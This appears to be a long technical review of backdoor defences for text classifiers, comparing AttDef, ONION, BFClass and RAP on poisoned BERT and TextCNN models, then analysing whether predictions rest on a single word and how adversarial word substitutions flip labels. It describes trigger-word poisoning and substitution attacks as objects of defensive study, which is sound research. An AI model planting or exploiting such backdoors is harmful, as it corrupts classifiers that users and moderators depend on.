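A defender who also has the training data can add a list of suspected triggers. AttDef runs the filter and the attribution step over all the training texts and counts how often each word scores above the threshold in texts with the same label. A word goes on the list if its count reaches 0.5% of the training set size, or about 35 texts on SST-2. AttDef then masks the listed words in every text that ELECTRA flags, along with any other words in that text that score above the threshold.

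Masking replaces a word with the mask token from BERT's pretraining, which keeps the remaining words in their original positions. The poisoned model then classifies the masked text. Unlike BFClass, AttDef doesn't train a new model. It also needs only one forward and one backward pass per text, so it took 0.26 seconds for an SST-2 sentence, compared with 0.99 seconds for ONION.

### Results on BERT and TextCNN

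Li and colleagues trained five BERT models for each of their four attacks, three with trigger words and one with a fixed sentence. With the list of suspected triggers, AttDef gave these averages for BERT:

| Dataset | Fall in ASR (points) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Listed words that were triggers (%) | Clean texts that ELECTRA flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.64 | 2.08 | 19 | 23.8 |
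| OLID | 71.08 | 1.24 | 32 | 74.3 |
| AG News | 98.38 | 3.42 | 9 | 42.1 |
| IMDB | 85.77 | 4.78 | 4 | 93.0 |
| Average | 79.97 | 2.88 | 16 | 58.3 |

ELECTRA flagged nearly every IMDB review, because reviews that long almost always contain something unusual. It also flagged most OLID tweets, whose informal language differs from that of the books and encyclopedia articles ELECTRA was trained on.

Much of AttDef's success came from the list. Without it, AttDef lowered the ASR by 48.34 points and clean accuracy by 1.69, about the same as ONION (44.35 and 1.58). The list mattered most on OLID, where AttDef lowered the ASR by only 24 points without it. Each poisoned tweet contained three triggers, and Li and colleagues suspected that these shared the attribution. When they inserted only one trigger, the ASR fell by 61 points, though ONION still did better.

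AttDef did little against an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms instead of inserting new ones. On SST-2, it lowered the attack's ASR by less than three points, from 92%. Near-synonyms usually fit the sentence, which may be why neither the filter nor the attribution scores caught them.

For TextCNN, Li and colleagues report averages over two datasets and include BFClass for comparison:

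| Trigger | AttDef, fall in ASR | AttDef, loss of clean accuracy | BFClass, fall in ASR | BFClass, loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 80.89 | 10.49 | 14.10 | 0.81 |
| Medium-frequency words | 76.43 | 10.55 | 28.09 | −0.04 |
| Common words | 29.74 | 8.99 | −3.05 | 1.48 |
| Fixed sentence | 69.63 | 10.50 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Average | 64.17 | 10.13 | 9.79 | 0.89 |

AttDef blocked most of the backdoor attack on TextCNN, except when the triggers were common words, but it lowered accuracy on clean texts by about ten percentage points. BFClass, which does not change incoming texts, lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but barely weakened the attack.

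The ASR may have fallen only a little for common words because it was low to begin with. Li and colleagues don't give TextCNN's ASR before the defence, but in Qi and colleagues' tests on SST-2, an attack with common words had an ASR of only 58% on a BiLSTM. If the attack on TextCNN was similarly weak, a fall of 30 points would be a fairly good result.

### From lost accuracy to static embeddings

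Li and colleagues comment on the loss in two sentences. One begins: "This may be because the static embedding-based text classifiers are less robust". The other drops the "may be" and describes predictions on clean texts as "highly dependent on a single word", so that removing the word causes a large drop in accuracy. They don't spell out how the two sentences connect, but the explanation seems to need three premises:

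- Masking costs TextCNN more clean accuracy than it costs BERT.
- It costs more because TextCNN's predictions on clean texts rest on one word.
- They rest on one word because TextCNN's embeddings are static.

"May be" shows that this is a conjecture, and the experiment was not designed to test it. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost, but not how often removing exactly one word changes either model's prediction. They also did not vary the embeddings alone, so any other difference between the models could be the cause, including their exposure to the mask token, which appeared throughout BERT's pretraining but not in TextCNN's training.

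"Less robust" can only refer here to how much the defence hurts TextCNN's performance. Without TextCNN's ASR before the defence, the results can't show whether it was easier to poison than BERT. AttDef could still disable most of the attacks on it.

### Does masking cost TextCNN more?

Li and colleagues don't name the two datasets. Their plot of TextCNN's attribution scores uses SST-2, which is therefore almost certainly one of them. The other could be any of the remaining three, and BERT's averages depend on which one it was:

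| Second dataset, besides SST-2 | BERT, fall in ASR | BERT, loss of clean accuracy | TextCNN's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 67.86 | 1.66 | 8.47 |
| AG News | 81.51 | 2.75 | 7.38 |
| IMDB | 75.21 | 3.43 | 6.70 |

TextCNN lost at least 6.7 points more clean accuracy than BERT in every case. If the second dataset was OLID, the two models' ASRs fell by nearly the same amount (64 and 68 points), and the models differed almost entirely in clean accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because TextCNN lost between 9.0 and 10.6 points with all four kinds of trigger, and the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is below one point with 1,800 test texts in SST-2.

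The poison could in principle have caused some of the loss, because a poisoned model may react to a common trigger word such as "about" in an ordinary review. *TARE* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore recommends running a defence on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned before judging how much the defence harms performance. Li and colleagues ran this test on BERT, and the unpoisoned models lost 2.57 points on average, nearly as much as the poisoned ones. They report no such test for TextCNN. But TextCNN lost 10.49 points when the triggers were strings like "cf", which ordinary texts hardly ever contain. That was as much as it lost with the other triggers, so masking itself is the more likely cause.

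The ELECTRA filter is a bigger problem for the comparison. BERT lost 7.39 points of accuracy on SST-2 when Li and colleagues switched the filter off and used no list, but 1.77 with the filter on. ELECTRA flags 23.8% of the clean SST-2 texts, and 23.8% of 7.39 is 1.76. The filter apparently protected BERT's accuracy by keeping about three quarters of the clean texts from being masked, while BERT remained about as sensitive to masking as before.

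Comparing the two models is only fair if both used the ELECTRA filter. They probably did, because the TextCNN results are labelled AttDef, which in the BERT experiments means the full method, including ELECTRA. If so, and if the second dataset was OLID, about 49% of the clean texts reached the masking step, averaged over the two datasets. In the formula $q\,(b - c)$ from the previous section, $q is then at most 0.49$, and a loss of 10.13 points means accuracy on the masked texts fell by about 21 points. The same calculation for BERT gives a fall of 3.4 points.

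If TextCNN ran without the filter, it should be compared with unfiltered BERT. Unfiltered BERT lost an average of about 4.3 points on SST-2 and OLID without the list, and the list would probably have added a little to that loss. TextCNN's extra loss would then shrink from 8.5 points to less than six. TextCNN would still lose more than BERT, but BERT on SST-2 could also fairly be described as "highly dependent on a single word."

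BERT's loss also depended on which predictions the defender checked. In a variant of AttDef, the defender knows which label the attacker wants and masks words only in texts that receive it. This reduced BERT's loss on SST-2 without the filter from 7.39 points to 1.81. The drop is about three quarters, more than the half one would expect from checking about half of the texts. With the same model and dataset, changes to the defence moved the loss by more than five points, not far below the gap between BERT and TextCNN.

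### The threshold and the list

The two losses are hard to compare directly because AttDef lowers its threshold until the loss on clean validation texts reaches 2%. A loss of about two points is therefore roughly what the defender chose. Without the list, BERT's average losses on three of the four datasets were between 1.8 and 2.0 points. These figures are weak evidence of how sensitive BERT is, since a more resistant model would have received a lower threshold and lost more words.

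TextCNN lost five times the permitted amount. Unless its validation texts were very different from its test texts, no threshold in the permitted range can have met the limit. Even the mildest threshold, 0.99, may cause too large a loss if every flagged text still loses its highest-scoring word. BERT's loss of 7.39 points on SST-2 without the filter also exceeded the limit, and no list was involved there. Alternatively, the loss may come from masking the words on the list, which AttDef does regardless of the threshold. This seems to have happened to BERT on IMDB, where the loss reached 6.4 points with common trigger words.

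If the highest-scoring words accounted for TextCNN's loss, the experiment understates the difference between the models, because TextCNN would have lost ten points with the mildest masking available, while BERT lost about two with its threshold lowered as far as the rule allowed. If the list accounted for it, the loss may reflect how many words AttDef masked, and the experiment provides much less evidence about any single word.

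On average, only 16% of the words on the lists for BERT were triggers. For common triggers on IMDB, AttDef found all five, but its precision of 5% implies a list of about 100 words, about 95 of which were not triggers. For rare triggers on SST-2, the list had about two triggers and five other words. A clean text can therefore lose several words at once, some because they are on the list and others because of their scores in that text.

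Ordinary opinion words could easily end up on the list, because AttDef looks for words with high attribution scores in many texts with the same label, and "terrible" should score highly in many negative reviews. If TextCNN's list contained more of these words than BERT's, TextCNN would lose more accuracy even if it were no more sensitive than BERT to losing any one of them. Li and colleagues don't report the length or precision of TextCNN's list.

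For BERT with medium-frequency triggers on IMDB, the list contained no triggers, so its precision and recall were both zero. Yet the ASR fell by 90.7 points with the list and by 51.5 without it. Either the table contains an error or masking enough non-trigger words can disrupt the backdoor. If the table is correct, a large fall in ASR doesn't show that AttDef found the triggers.

TextCNN's accuracy before the defence is also missing. Guessing between two equally common labels would give 50% accuracy. If TextCNN started at 88%, close to Kim's best result on SST-2, a ten-point loss would remove about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it started at 70%, close to the CNN's accuracy in the BFClass tests, the same loss would remove half.

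### A check with ONION

ONION offers a cleaner comparison, though of a different static classifier. Besides tuning ONION's threshold, Qi and colleagues ran it on SST-2 with the threshold fixed at zero, which means that ONION deleted exactly the same words from the clean texts for the BiLSTM as for BERT. These were the losses of clean accuracy, in points:

| Model under test | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
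| Never poisoned | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Rare trigger words | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| Medium-frequency words | 1.82 | 3.13 |
| Common words | 1.77 | 4.02 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.99 | 1.85 |

The models that were never poisoned lost almost the same amount. Among the poisoned ones, BERT lost 2.7 points on average and the BiLSTM lost 1.6. This is the opposite of what the claim about static embeddings would suggest, and it shows that losing words does not always hurt a static classifier more.

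Both results can be right, since ONION tends to keep the opinion words that AttDef is likely to mask. A BiLSTM also lacks TextCNN's max-pooling, so the extra loss of accuracy might be specific to TextCNN rather than common to static classifiers. Running AttDef on a BiLSTM, or on TextCNN with one masked word per text, would help to distinguish these explanations. Nobody appears to have published either experiment or a replication of the original one.

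## Measuring whether a prediction rests on one word

In the AttDef experiment, masking lowered TextCNN's clean accuracy by about ten points, and Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to predictions that depend on a single word. Anyone with a trained classifier can check for this dependence by taking a text it labels correctly, deleting each word in turn, and rerunning the classifier each time, with the deleted word restored before the next is removed. If any deletion changes the label, the prediction rests on one word.

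Write $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text $x$ without its $i$-th word. The single-word reliance of a classifier $f$ is the share of its correct predictions that some one-word deletion flips:

$$\frac{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) = y,\; f(x_{\setminus i}) \neq y \text{ for some } i\}}{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) = y\}}$$

A text of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ runs of the classifier, which is cheap for tweets and single sentences.

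The stripped-down TextCNN shows what the measure picks up. Compare "a moving film" with "a moving, tender film", where "tender" has a response of 1.6 on the positive filter:

| Text | Highest positive response | Second-highest | Highest negative response | Score | Score without "moving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a moving film | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| a moving, tender film | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

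As before, the first text changes its label without "moving". In the second, "tender" then gives the highest positive response, so the label stays the same. The two texts have the same score, so the classifier assigns both predictions the same confidence. In this network, the outcome depends on whether the second-highest positive response exceeds the highest negative one, not on the size of the highest response. Even if "moving" scored 20, the first text would still change its label without it.

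Reliance therefore depends on the text as well as the model, so a figure for it can only be interpreted together with the dataset. Reliance on one word also differs from what AttDef measured, because AttDef often masks several words at once. Masking both "moving" and "tender" would flip the prediction for the second text, although that prediction doesn't rest on one word.

### Substitution, insertion, attribution and word order

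Many published experiments measure something close to single-word reliance that is easily mistaken for it. The most common example is substitution, which removes one word's evidence and adds another's. No single deletion changes the label of "a moving, tender film", but replacing "a" with "dull" does if "dull" has a response of 3.0 on the negative filter. Inserting "dull" anywhere in the text has the same effect. A classifier can therefore be very sensitive to substitution and insertion without relying on any one word already in the text. However, if no replacement for a word can change the label, not even a neutral filler, then blanking out the word can't change it either.

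A high attribution score for a word does not prove that the prediction relies on it. AttDef's method gives "moving" a score of 2.0 in both of the texts above and "tender" a score of zero, but only one of the predictions flips.

Scores based on gradients may not reflect the model's behaviour at all. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a test with HotFlip, a method that uses the gradient to choose which word to replace. In an ordinary sentiment classifier, one replacement changed the label of 31.7% of the texts. The researchers then altered the model so that its gradients pointed to the first word of each text. HotFlip now usually replaced that word first, without changing the label, and a similar share of texts (31.4%) needed two replacements.

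Ignoring word order is also a separate property from relying on one word. The stripped-down TextCNN gives the same label to any arrangement of the same words, whether one word or twenty support that label.

### What a trigger can withstand

The word "fragile" doesn't quite fit a triggered prediction. The measure above excludes such a prediction because it is wrong, but one can still apply the same deletion test. In "a moving film cf", only deleting "cf" flips the label. Adding a word of praise flips it only if that word outscores the trigger.

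In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted the trigger "cf" in BERT classifiers for Amazon reviews, then inserted it into 20,000 texts of 200 random words each. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.6% for a model trained on poisoned data and 99.98% for one in which they had altered only the trigger's embedding row. They compare poisoned training with adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its label when someone changes the input slightly. The attacker adds the trigger to many complete texts from another class and gives them all the same label, so the model learns to keep that label whatever surrounds the trigger.

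Their defence makes use of this stubbornness. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word $r$, such as "mb". Adding $r$ to a text lowers the probability of the protected label by some amount $\delta(x) = p(x) - p(r \oplus x)$. The defender adjusts only the embedding row of $r$, using clean texts with the protected label, to minimise the average of

$$\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}} - \delta(x)]_+ + [\delta(x) - c_{\text{up}}]_+$$

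where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero and $\lambda$ is a weight, normally 1. The first term penalises a drop smaller than $c_{\text{low}}$ (0.1, for example), and the second penalises a drop larger than $c_{\text{up}}$. The result is a word that disturbs ordinary predictions noticeably but not violently.

At test time, the classifier runs again on each text it has assigned the protected label, this time with $r$ at the front. For example, adding "mb" might lower the label's probability from 0.95 to 0.80 for a typical clean text, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a text with a trigger. The second drop is below the defence's threshold, so the defence rejects the text. The defender sets this threshold using clean texts, based on how many false alarms are acceptable. RAP needs two classifier runs for each text it checks, regardless of the text's length.

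RAP works because a prediction that depends entirely on one word can be extremely robust to every change except the loss of that word. For a strong trigger, "less robust" and "highly dependent on a single word" are therefore nearly opposites, although the 2023 claim pairs them. Both descriptions fit "a moving film", because "moving" is only moderately strong and a single word with a negative response of 2.1 would overturn the label. Whether an ordinary one-word prediction is also fragile to other changes depends on how strong the word is, which a deletion test doesn't measure.

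### Deleting the highest-ranked word

The idea of testing a network by removing words goes back at least to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They proposed erasing parts of what a network works with, from single numbers in a word vector to whole words, phrases and internal units, and measuring the effect on its decisions. For a single word, the effect is its omission score, the fall in the probability of the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

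$$\text{WO}_i = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

In a classifier with two labels, deleting the word with the highest omission score is enough to test whether the prediction rests on one word. If this deletion doesn't push the probability of the predicted label below one half, no other single deletion will.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, come closest to measuring whether a prediction rests on one word for both static and contextual embeddings. To test how well attention weights identify the words that matter, they deleted the highest-ranked word and counted how many predictions changed. Each classifier had an encoder followed by the same attention layer, which computes a weighted average over the positions in the text. The encoder was BERT, a bidirectional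 LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a convolutional network (CNN), or an MLP, which processes each word on its own. All but BERT used frozen static vectors. They used five datasets with two labels each: SST, IMDB, two topics from AG News, tweets about side effects of drugs, and hospital discharge summaries.

They ranked the words by attention weight, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. The share of predictions that changed after one deletion, averaged over the datasets, was (in per cent):

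| Classifier | Ranked by attention | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| LSTM | 6.2 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GRU | 6.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| MLP | 8.0 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| CNN | 9.3 | 10.1 | 13.9 |

With the best ranking, one deletion changed the CNN's predictions more than twice as often as BERT's. The 2023 claim predicts this pattern, which also fits the hint in the BFClass results that removing a word flips a CNN's prediction more often than a contextual model's. Even so, about 86% of the CNN's predictions stayed the same after the deletion.

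The figures are lower limits, because some other word might have flipped the label when the highest-ranked one did not. The size of the shortfall probably differs between models. In BERT, the vector at each position already contains information from the whole text, so the attention layer may give a high weight to a position whose own word hardly affects the prediction. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that attention is a better guide when the vectors it weights contain less context. BERT's low figure could mean that its predictions rarely rest on one word, or that the ranking rarely finds the word they rest on.

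*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced one token with a close neighbour in 500 sentences and tracked the change through BERT. The distance between the original and altered internal vectors grew at every layer except the last. The growing distance makes the effect of one token hard to read from a single position in the upper layers, but it doesn't show that any label would change.

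Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that models that applied attention directly to the word vectors changed their decisions after losing a much smaller share of the attention weights than models with a recurrent or convolutional network in between. This test erased weights but left the words in the input. A recurrent network can spread a word's information over its neighbours, so erasing one weight may remove only part of the information that would be lost by deleting the word itself, as Chrysostomou and Aletras did.

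The study has other limits as a test of TextCNN. Its CNN averages each filter's outputs over positions, whereas TextCNN keeps the maximum. The counts also include predictions that were already wrong, and the CNN made more of those on most of the datasets. On SST, for example, its F1 score was about 0.75, against 0.90 for BERT. Finally, the averages combine datasets with very different results. Averaged over the five classifiers, one deletion changed 24.1% of predictions on SST but only 10.3% on IMDB and 5.2% on AG News, so a comparison on SST alone could look quite different.

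### How many words it takes

The same researchers also kept deleting words in order of rank until the prediction changed. Here they added three rankings that don't use attention. One is the omission score. Another multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that vector. The third, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The share of a text's words that had to go, averaged over the datasets and over two versions of the attention layer, was (in per cent):

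| Ranking | BERT | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 52 | 44 | 27 |
| Omission score | 44 | 42 | 43 |
| Word vector times gradient | 73 | 41 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 55 | 33 | 26 |

When words are deleted in order of omission score, the difference between the models disappears. The omission score is a poor guide after the first deletion, so this result doesn't show that the models rely on single words equally. In "a moving, tender film", deleting "tender" on its own changes nothing, so its omission score is zero, the same as for "a". After "moving" is deleted, the next deletion might therefore be "a", leaving "tender", which now carries the label. Because any ranking can miss a smaller set of deletions that changes the label, the most informative figure for each model is its lowest, which is 44% for BERT, 33% for the LSTM and 26% for the CNN. By this measure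 BERT's predictions withstand the most deletion, though a better ranking might lower its figure.

However, the omission score is exact for the first deletion because all five datasets have two labels. These runs therefore also measure how often BERT, the LSTM and the CNN rely on a single word. Chrysostomou and Aletras report how many words had to be deleted in this ranking's order to change a prediction, but not how often deleting one was enough.

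Which words disappear can matter more than how many. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, trained classifiers on unedited text and tested them on text without stop words, the very common words such as "an", "of" and "the". The test texts also lost their punctuation and capitals. On SST-2, this removed nearly half of all tokens. The CNN and the LSTM, both with a maximum over positions, used frozen fastText vectors in the runs below. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points:

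| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| TREC-6 (questions, six types) | 42.7 | 21.4 | 48.1 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| BBC News (five topics) | 1.3 | −0.4 | 5.2 |

BERT lost the most on every dataset. On SST-2, stop words account for most of its loss, since removing only the punctuation and capitals lowered its accuracy by about one point. The CNN was a much weaker classifier, with 72% accuracy on SST-2 compared with BERT's 91%, but it lost a smaller share of its lead over guessing. The large losses on TREC-6 are unsurprising because only about two words of an average question remained, and stop-word lists usually include "who", "where" and "how", which reveal the type of question.

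These results go against the general claim that static classifiers lose more accuracy when words are removed, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that static classifiers lose more when the removed words are the few they rely on. A CNN that relies on a few opinion words would lose little accuracy without "the" and "of", but a lot if a defence masked the opinion words. ONION's small effect on the BiLSTM's clean accuracy is also consistent with the narrower claim.

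Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text to find the few words that are enough to produce the same prediction. It reduces "A moving, tender film" to "moving", which gets a positive label on its own. The word still isn't necessary for that label, as the deletion test has shown.

Zhang and colleagues used input reduction as an attack in the Text-CRS experiments, on BERT and on an LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors. The LSTM withstood the attack on 41% of AG News texts, 31% of Amazon reviews and 31% of IMDB reviews. BERT withstood it more often, on 57%, 42% and 36% respectively. However, the attack could remove as many words as it needed, so these figures don't show how often a prediction rested on one word.

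They also built classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that deleting a limited number of words won't change the label. The method blanks out each word with a fixed probability, classifies up to 100,000 such copies of a text, and returns the most common label. A text with one more word missing resembles many of these copies, so a large enough majority for one label guarantees that it will stay the same after a certain number of deletions. The guarantee covers more deletions when the majority is larger or the text is shorter.

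Zhang and colleagues trained both models on texts with some words blanked out. With 30% of the words blanked out, the LSTM's certified accuracy (the share of texts with a correct label and a guarantee of any size) was within about one point of its ordinary accuracy on all three datasets. At 70%, certified accuracy was on average 2.5 points lower for the LSTM and 3.0 points lower for BERT. These results show that an LSTM with frozen static vectors can learn to classify texts well without most of their words. They are little evidence of how much classifiers in normal use rely on single words, because those classifiers don't have this training.

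### Shuffled texts

Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, shuffled the words of texts that a classifier had labelled correctly and checked whether the label stayed the same. On SST-2, the label stayed the same for 93% of the texts with a CNN, 92% with an LSTM and 83% with BERT-large. On the TREC-6 questions, the figures were 86%, 94% and 67%. ULMFiT, an LSTM first trained to predict words in running text and then trained on the task, came close to BERT-large on both datasets (83% and 71%).

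Taware and colleagues then added shuffled sentences to the training data as an extra class. BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled SST-2 sentences in the test set, while the CNN recognised 61% and the LSTM 33%. They conclude that classifiers rely too much on keywords, and that even BERT's grasp of grammar is doubtful. The results support them on word order, but shuffling leaves every keyword in the sentence, so it can't show whether a prediction depends on one keyword or several.

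### Replacing one word

Substitution makes BERT look far more dependent on single words than deletion does. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define two measures. The flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word $w$ is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when $w$ replaces some word in the text, at whichever position works. The robustness $\rho$ of a classifier is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position works. With $V$ for the vocabulary, the two are related by

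$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

Computing these exactly requires trying every word at every position, which for BERT took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR, another collection of film-review sentences. The values of $\rho$ were 90.9% and 83.8%, so an average word could flip about 9% of the news items and 16% of the film reviews. Of the words in the vocabulary, 95% could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

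The last figure is remarkable because nobody had poisoned these models. On a dataset with two equally common labels, a planted trigger that never fails has a $\kappa$ of about 50%, since it can't flip the texts that already have the attacker's label. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ordinary words, because they count as successful if they work at just one position in a text, while a trigger is supposed to work anywhere.

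Xu and colleagues then built an attack from the 50 most powerful words, with a filter that kept the new text similar to the old one. Changing a single word flipped 82.7% of BERT's correct predictions on AG News and 93.5% on MR. Human judges thought the original label still applied to 87% and 93% of the altered texts, respectively. The deletion tests don't support reading these flip rates as the share of predictions that rest on one word. Removing the highest-ranked word changed about 6% of BERT's predictions, although those tests used other datasets and give only a lower limit.

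TextFooler, an older attack, combines the two kinds of test by finding the words whose deletion changes the prediction most and then replacing them with near-synonyms. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded against BERT on 72.4% of the MR reviews and needed only one replacement in about half of those cases, so one near-synonym was enough to flip about 36% of BERT's correct predictions on MR. The same calculation gives 11% for AG News.

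In the Text-CRS experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran TextFooler against an LSTM with static embeddings and against BERT, whose embeddings are contextual. The attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 2.5% on AG News, 0.1% on Amazon reviews and 0% on IMDB, and BERT's to 6.7%, 15.4% and 21.8%. BERT was harder to fool, but since TextFooler may replace many words in a text, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single word.

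### Static predictions that no single word can overturn

Some predictions of classifiers with static embeddings provably don't rest on one word. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied CNNs and LSTMs with several kinds of static vector. The maximal safe radius of a word in a text is the largest distance its vector can move, in any direction, without changing the label. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they calculated a distance that is certainly safe and set an upper limit by searching for replacements that changed the label.

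For some IMDB reviews and a CNN with small, task-specific word vectors, the safe distance was larger than the whole space of word vectors, so no replacement of a single word could change the label. Blanking out a word could not change it either, provided that the blank's vector lies in the same space. The proof applies to only some texts and models, but it shows that static vectors do not always make a prediction depend on one word.

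The share of words with a successful replacement varied widely between texts. In one AG News item, which the model labelled with 53% confidence, the search found a successful replacement for 47 of the 48 words. In another, labelled with 86% confidence, it found none for any of the 42 words. A third item, about sport, had three vulnerable words out of 33, and replacing "championship" with "wrestling" changed its label to world news. Across 100 texts, the search succeeded on average for about 80% of the words in SST sentences and 40% to 47% of the words in IMDB reviews when the models used GloVe vectors. With vectors trained on the task, the figures fell to 52% and 6%. Two static classifiers can therefore differ as much as one would expect a static and a contextual classifier to differ.

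La Malfa and colleagues also come closest to showing that one-word predictions are especially fragile. Both the CNNs and the LSTMs were more robust on texts with several strongly positive or negative words, just as "tender" keeps the label from changing when "moving" is deleted. They suggest that a classifier of any design is more robust when the evidence is spread over the text. But they compared safe distances across texts without first checking which predictions a deletion would flip, and they tested no contextual model. A direct test would divide each classifier's correct predictions into those that a single deletion flips and those that no single deletion flips, then try the same substitutions and insertions on both groups. None of the experiments described here did this for either family.

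## Competing explanations of the difference

The deletion tests suggest that a CNN's predictions depend on single words more often than BERT's, but static vectors may not be the reason. The difference could also come from how TextCNN combines words, its lack of attention between them, its lack of training on masked text, or its lower accuracy. A developer could change any of these and keep the static vectors, so if one of them explains the difference, the 2023 claim is wrong about the cause.

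### Keeping only the highest response

Pooling is the step that reduces the responses to a text's words to one number: a maximum in TextCNN, an average in fastText, which is just as static. Suppose a filter with a one-word window gives the $n$ words of a text the responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and write $r_{(1)}$ and $r_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest. Deleting word $i$ changes the maximum by

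$$\Delta_{\max} = \begin{cases} -(r_{(1)} - r_{(2)}) & \text{if word } i \text{ has the highest response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With an average $\bar r$ instead, the responses of the remaining words add up to $n\bar r - r_i$, so the change is

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{n\bar r - r_i}{n-1} - \bar r = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{n-1}$$

Deleting a word nearly always changes an average slightly, and the effect shrinks as the text gets longer. Most deletions don't change a maximum, but a single deletion can change it a lot, even in a text of 500 words.

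Whether this makes predictions more dependent on one word varies with the text. Two invented reviews illustrate this, using the stripped-down TextCNN from the earlier sections. In the first, the positive filter responds to "superb" at 3.0 and to five mildly favourable words at 0.5 each, and the negative filter responds to "slow" at 1.0. In the second, the positive filter responds to "moving" at 2.0 and "tender" at 1.6, and the negative filter responds to three unfavourable words at 0.9 each.

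| Review | Pooling | Score | Score without the strongest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", five weak favourable words, "slow" | Maximum | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| "superb", five weak favourable words, "slow" | Average | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| "moving", "tender", three unfavourable words | Maximum | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| "moving", "tender", three unfavourable words | Average | 0.18 | −0.28 |

Both classifiers use the same fixed vectors. In the first review, the maximum counts only one of the five weak words, so removing "superb" flips the label. The average adds up all five and keeps the label. In the second review, the maximum counts only one of the three complaints, and the average flips the label instead.

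A full-sized TextCNN has many more filters. In Kim's version, the winning windows of the 300 filters cover 1,200 word positions in total, so an average word in an SST-2 sentence lies in about 62 of them, and an average word in an IMDB review in about five. But many of those windows hardly matter, because max pooling keeps each filter's highest response even when it is weak. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained small TextCNNs on reviews and looked for a threshold for each filter above which its response usually agreed with the network's prediction. Setting every pooled value below its threshold to zero removed about 44% of the values and slightly raised accuracy on film reviews.

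They also split each response into contributions from individual words. For one filter, the window "still working perfect" scored 6.42, and "perfect" contributed 3.62 of that. Replacing "perfect" with a neutral blank would lower the window's score to 2.80, and the filter would then output the higher of 2.80 and the next-best window's score. A single filter often detected several unrelated kinds of phrase, and some filters gave strongly negative scores to words such as "not". One word can therefore account for much of a filter's output, but other filters in the network may respond to other evidence in the same sentence.

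The main evidence that pooling doesn't fully explain the difference comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion test, in which the CNN averaged its outputs, yet one deletion changed its predictions more than twice as often as BERT's. *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2018) also found no consistent disadvantage from taking maxima. It split three datasets so that the phrases most typical of each label in the test texts never occurred in training, and measured how much accuracy fell compared with a random split. On IMDB with two labels, fastText lost 8.0 points, a TextCNN lost 9.1, and Deep Sets, which processes each word separately and then takes maxima, lost 8.6. On the two larger datasets, fastText lost more than either. However, these tests replace all the familiar keywords at once, and a classifier could do badly on them yet tolerate the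 loss of any single word.

*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) altered the pooling step, keeping each filter's second-highest or a lower response instead of the highest. Accuracy varied with no clear pattern, so the lower responses apparently also carry useful evidence. One could isolate pooling's effect on single-word reliance by training two TextCNNs that differ only in whether they take a maximum or an average, then deleting one word at a time from the same texts.

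### Attention between words

Self-attention can copy part of a word's meaning into its neighbours' vectors, but this would explain BERT's advantage only if the word were removed after this copying. In "a moving film", for example, BERT's vector for "film" may well contain traces of "moving", which would survive if an experimenter erased the vector at "moving" in an upper layer. But AttDef masks the word in the input, so BERT computes every vector afresh from "a", a mask and "film", the same input it would receive if "tedious" were masked in "a tedious film".

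When a word is removed from a text, static and contextual classifiers have the same remaining words as input. BERT can outperform a static classifier only by using those words better. For example, if "wonderful" is removed from a review, BERT could combine "I stayed until the end" with "which I rarely do" to classify the review as positive.

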